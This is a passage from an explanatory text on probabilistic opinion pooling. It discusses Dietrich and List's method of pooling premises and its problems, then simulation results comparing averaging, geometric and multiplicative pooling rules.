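### Pooling the premises first

In *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two*, Dietrich and List (2017) require independence only for the premises. The group first pools its members' probabilities for these basic propositions, and the results constrain its probabilities for all other propositions. For a conjunction such as "rain and heat", they suggest combining the group's probabilities for rain and for heat with an estimate of the correlation between them. The group could obtain that estimate by pooling the correlations implied by its members' probabilities.

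For births and oil prices, the committee assigns a probability of 0.50 to each of the premises A and B. Both members' probabilities imply a correlation of zero, so the committee assigns "A and B" a probability of 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25, and the two events stay independent.

Dietrich and List offer two main reasons for keeping independence for the premises. First, a person's opinion about a basic proposition may influence her opinions about compounds but not the other way round, so the compounds add nothing relevant to the basic proposition. Second, a group that reasons from premises to conclusions resembles a rational agent with reasons for its views.

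Even when independence applies only to the premises, the group's probabilities for them must be weighted averages of its members' probabilities, with the same weights for every premise, if the premises contain a minimal inconsistent set of three or more and the group respects unanimous certainty that one premise implies another. For yes/no judgments, analogous conditions lead to dictatorship.

One drawback of the method is that logic doesn't determine which propositions are basic. Dietrich and List suggest counting a proposition as basic if a suitable language expresses it with a sentence that contains no "not", "and" or "or", but which propositions qualify then depends on the language. The choice of basic propositions affects the resulting probabilities. If the committee counted "A and B" as a third premise and averaged the members' probabilities for it too, its probability would go back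 to 0.34.

The group may also override an agreement about a conclusion. Suppose one member gives A a probability of 0 and B 0.8, while the other gives A 0.8 and B 0. Each is certain that A and B won't happen together. The premises A and B each average 0.4, so a committee that treats them as independent gives "A and B" a probability of 0.16. Dietrich and List defend this by noting that such a consensus may be spurious, because the members do not agree on its basis. Here each member rejects the other's reason for excluding "A and B". Whether the group should keep the conclusion depends on whether it values the members' agreement itself or only the reasons behind it.

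The correlation step can also produce incoherent results. Suppose one member gives premises A and B a probability of 0.5 each and is certain that they are either both true or both false, a correlation of 1. The other gives A 0.9 and B 0.1 and is certain that B implies A, a correlation of about 0.11. The pooled probabilities are 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, and the average correlation is about 0.56. Together these imply a probability of about 0.33 for "A and B", which is more than the probability of B. The committee would have to lower the correlation before using it, whereas averaging the probabilities of every proposition never requires such an adjustment.

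### Which rule suits which evidence?

In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) used simulations to measure how much accuracy a group loses with the wrong rule. They created situations in which two sources give probabilities for the same yes/no question and the true probability is known. In each situation, they ran 100,000 rounds and compared several rules with an ideal forecaster who knows the true probability but not the outcome.

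They measured the loss with the logarithmic score. If a forecaster divides her money between yes and no in proportion to her probabilities, and the winning bet pays double, a loss of one bit means she ends up with half as much as the ideal forecaster. The table shows the average loss in bits per round.

| How the two reports arise | Average | Geometric pool | Multiplicative pool |
|---|---|---|---|
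| Each report describes a different case, and only one of the cases applies | 0 | 0.002 | 0.085 |
| The sources have independent evidence and start from a probability of 1/2 | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0 |
| The same, but both sources exaggerate by doubling their log odds | 0.015 | 0 | 0.118 |

An ambiguous question is an example of the first situation. Suppose a claim about "Cambridge" has a probability of 0.30 if "Cambridge" means the English city and 0.80 if it means the one in Massachusetts, and both readings are equally likely. The claim then has a probability of 0.55, the average of the two. The geometric pool gives 0.57 and the multiplicative pool gives 0.63.

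In the second situation, two reports of 0.80 justify a probability of 0.94, but averaging them gives 0.80, which is too cautious. A forecaster who averages loses 0.089 bits per round and, after ten rounds, typically has about 54 percent as much money as the ideal forecaster.

The table contains zeros because Tammet and colleagues designed each situation so that one rule would be exactly right. The other figures are more informative. Geometric pooling never loses more than 0.070 bits here, while averaging loses up to 0.089 and multiplicative pooling up to 0.118. A group that doesn't know how its members formed their opinions therefore has some reason to prefer geometric pooling, but three artificial situations are little evidence of how often each kind occurs in practice.

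The choice of rule matters less if the group only has to act on whatever is more likely than not. Tammet and colleagues prove that for two reports strictly between 0 and 1, all three rules exceed 1/2 exactly when the reports add up to more than 1. With other thresholds, the rules can lead to different decisions. If the group acts only above 0.60, it acts on reports of 0.30 and 0.80 under the multiplicative pool but not under the other two.

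Members of most committees probably share some of their evidence but not all of it. Geometric pooling was exactly right when both sources had the same evidence. Tammet and colleagues also tested a case in which each source had one shared and one private observation. They multiplied both log odds by the same number before adding them. That number is 1/2 for geometric pooling and 1 for multiplicative pooling. The best number was 0.6, but a loss of 0.044 bits per round remained, because the right correction depends on what the shared observation was in each round.

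The tests covered two sources and one yes/no question at a time, so they do not show how the rules perform when a committee needs coherent answers to several connected questions. They also assumed that the group knew how its reports arose. If committee members can still talk to one another, they can share what they know before stating their probabilities, which is simpler than estimating how much their evidence overlaps.
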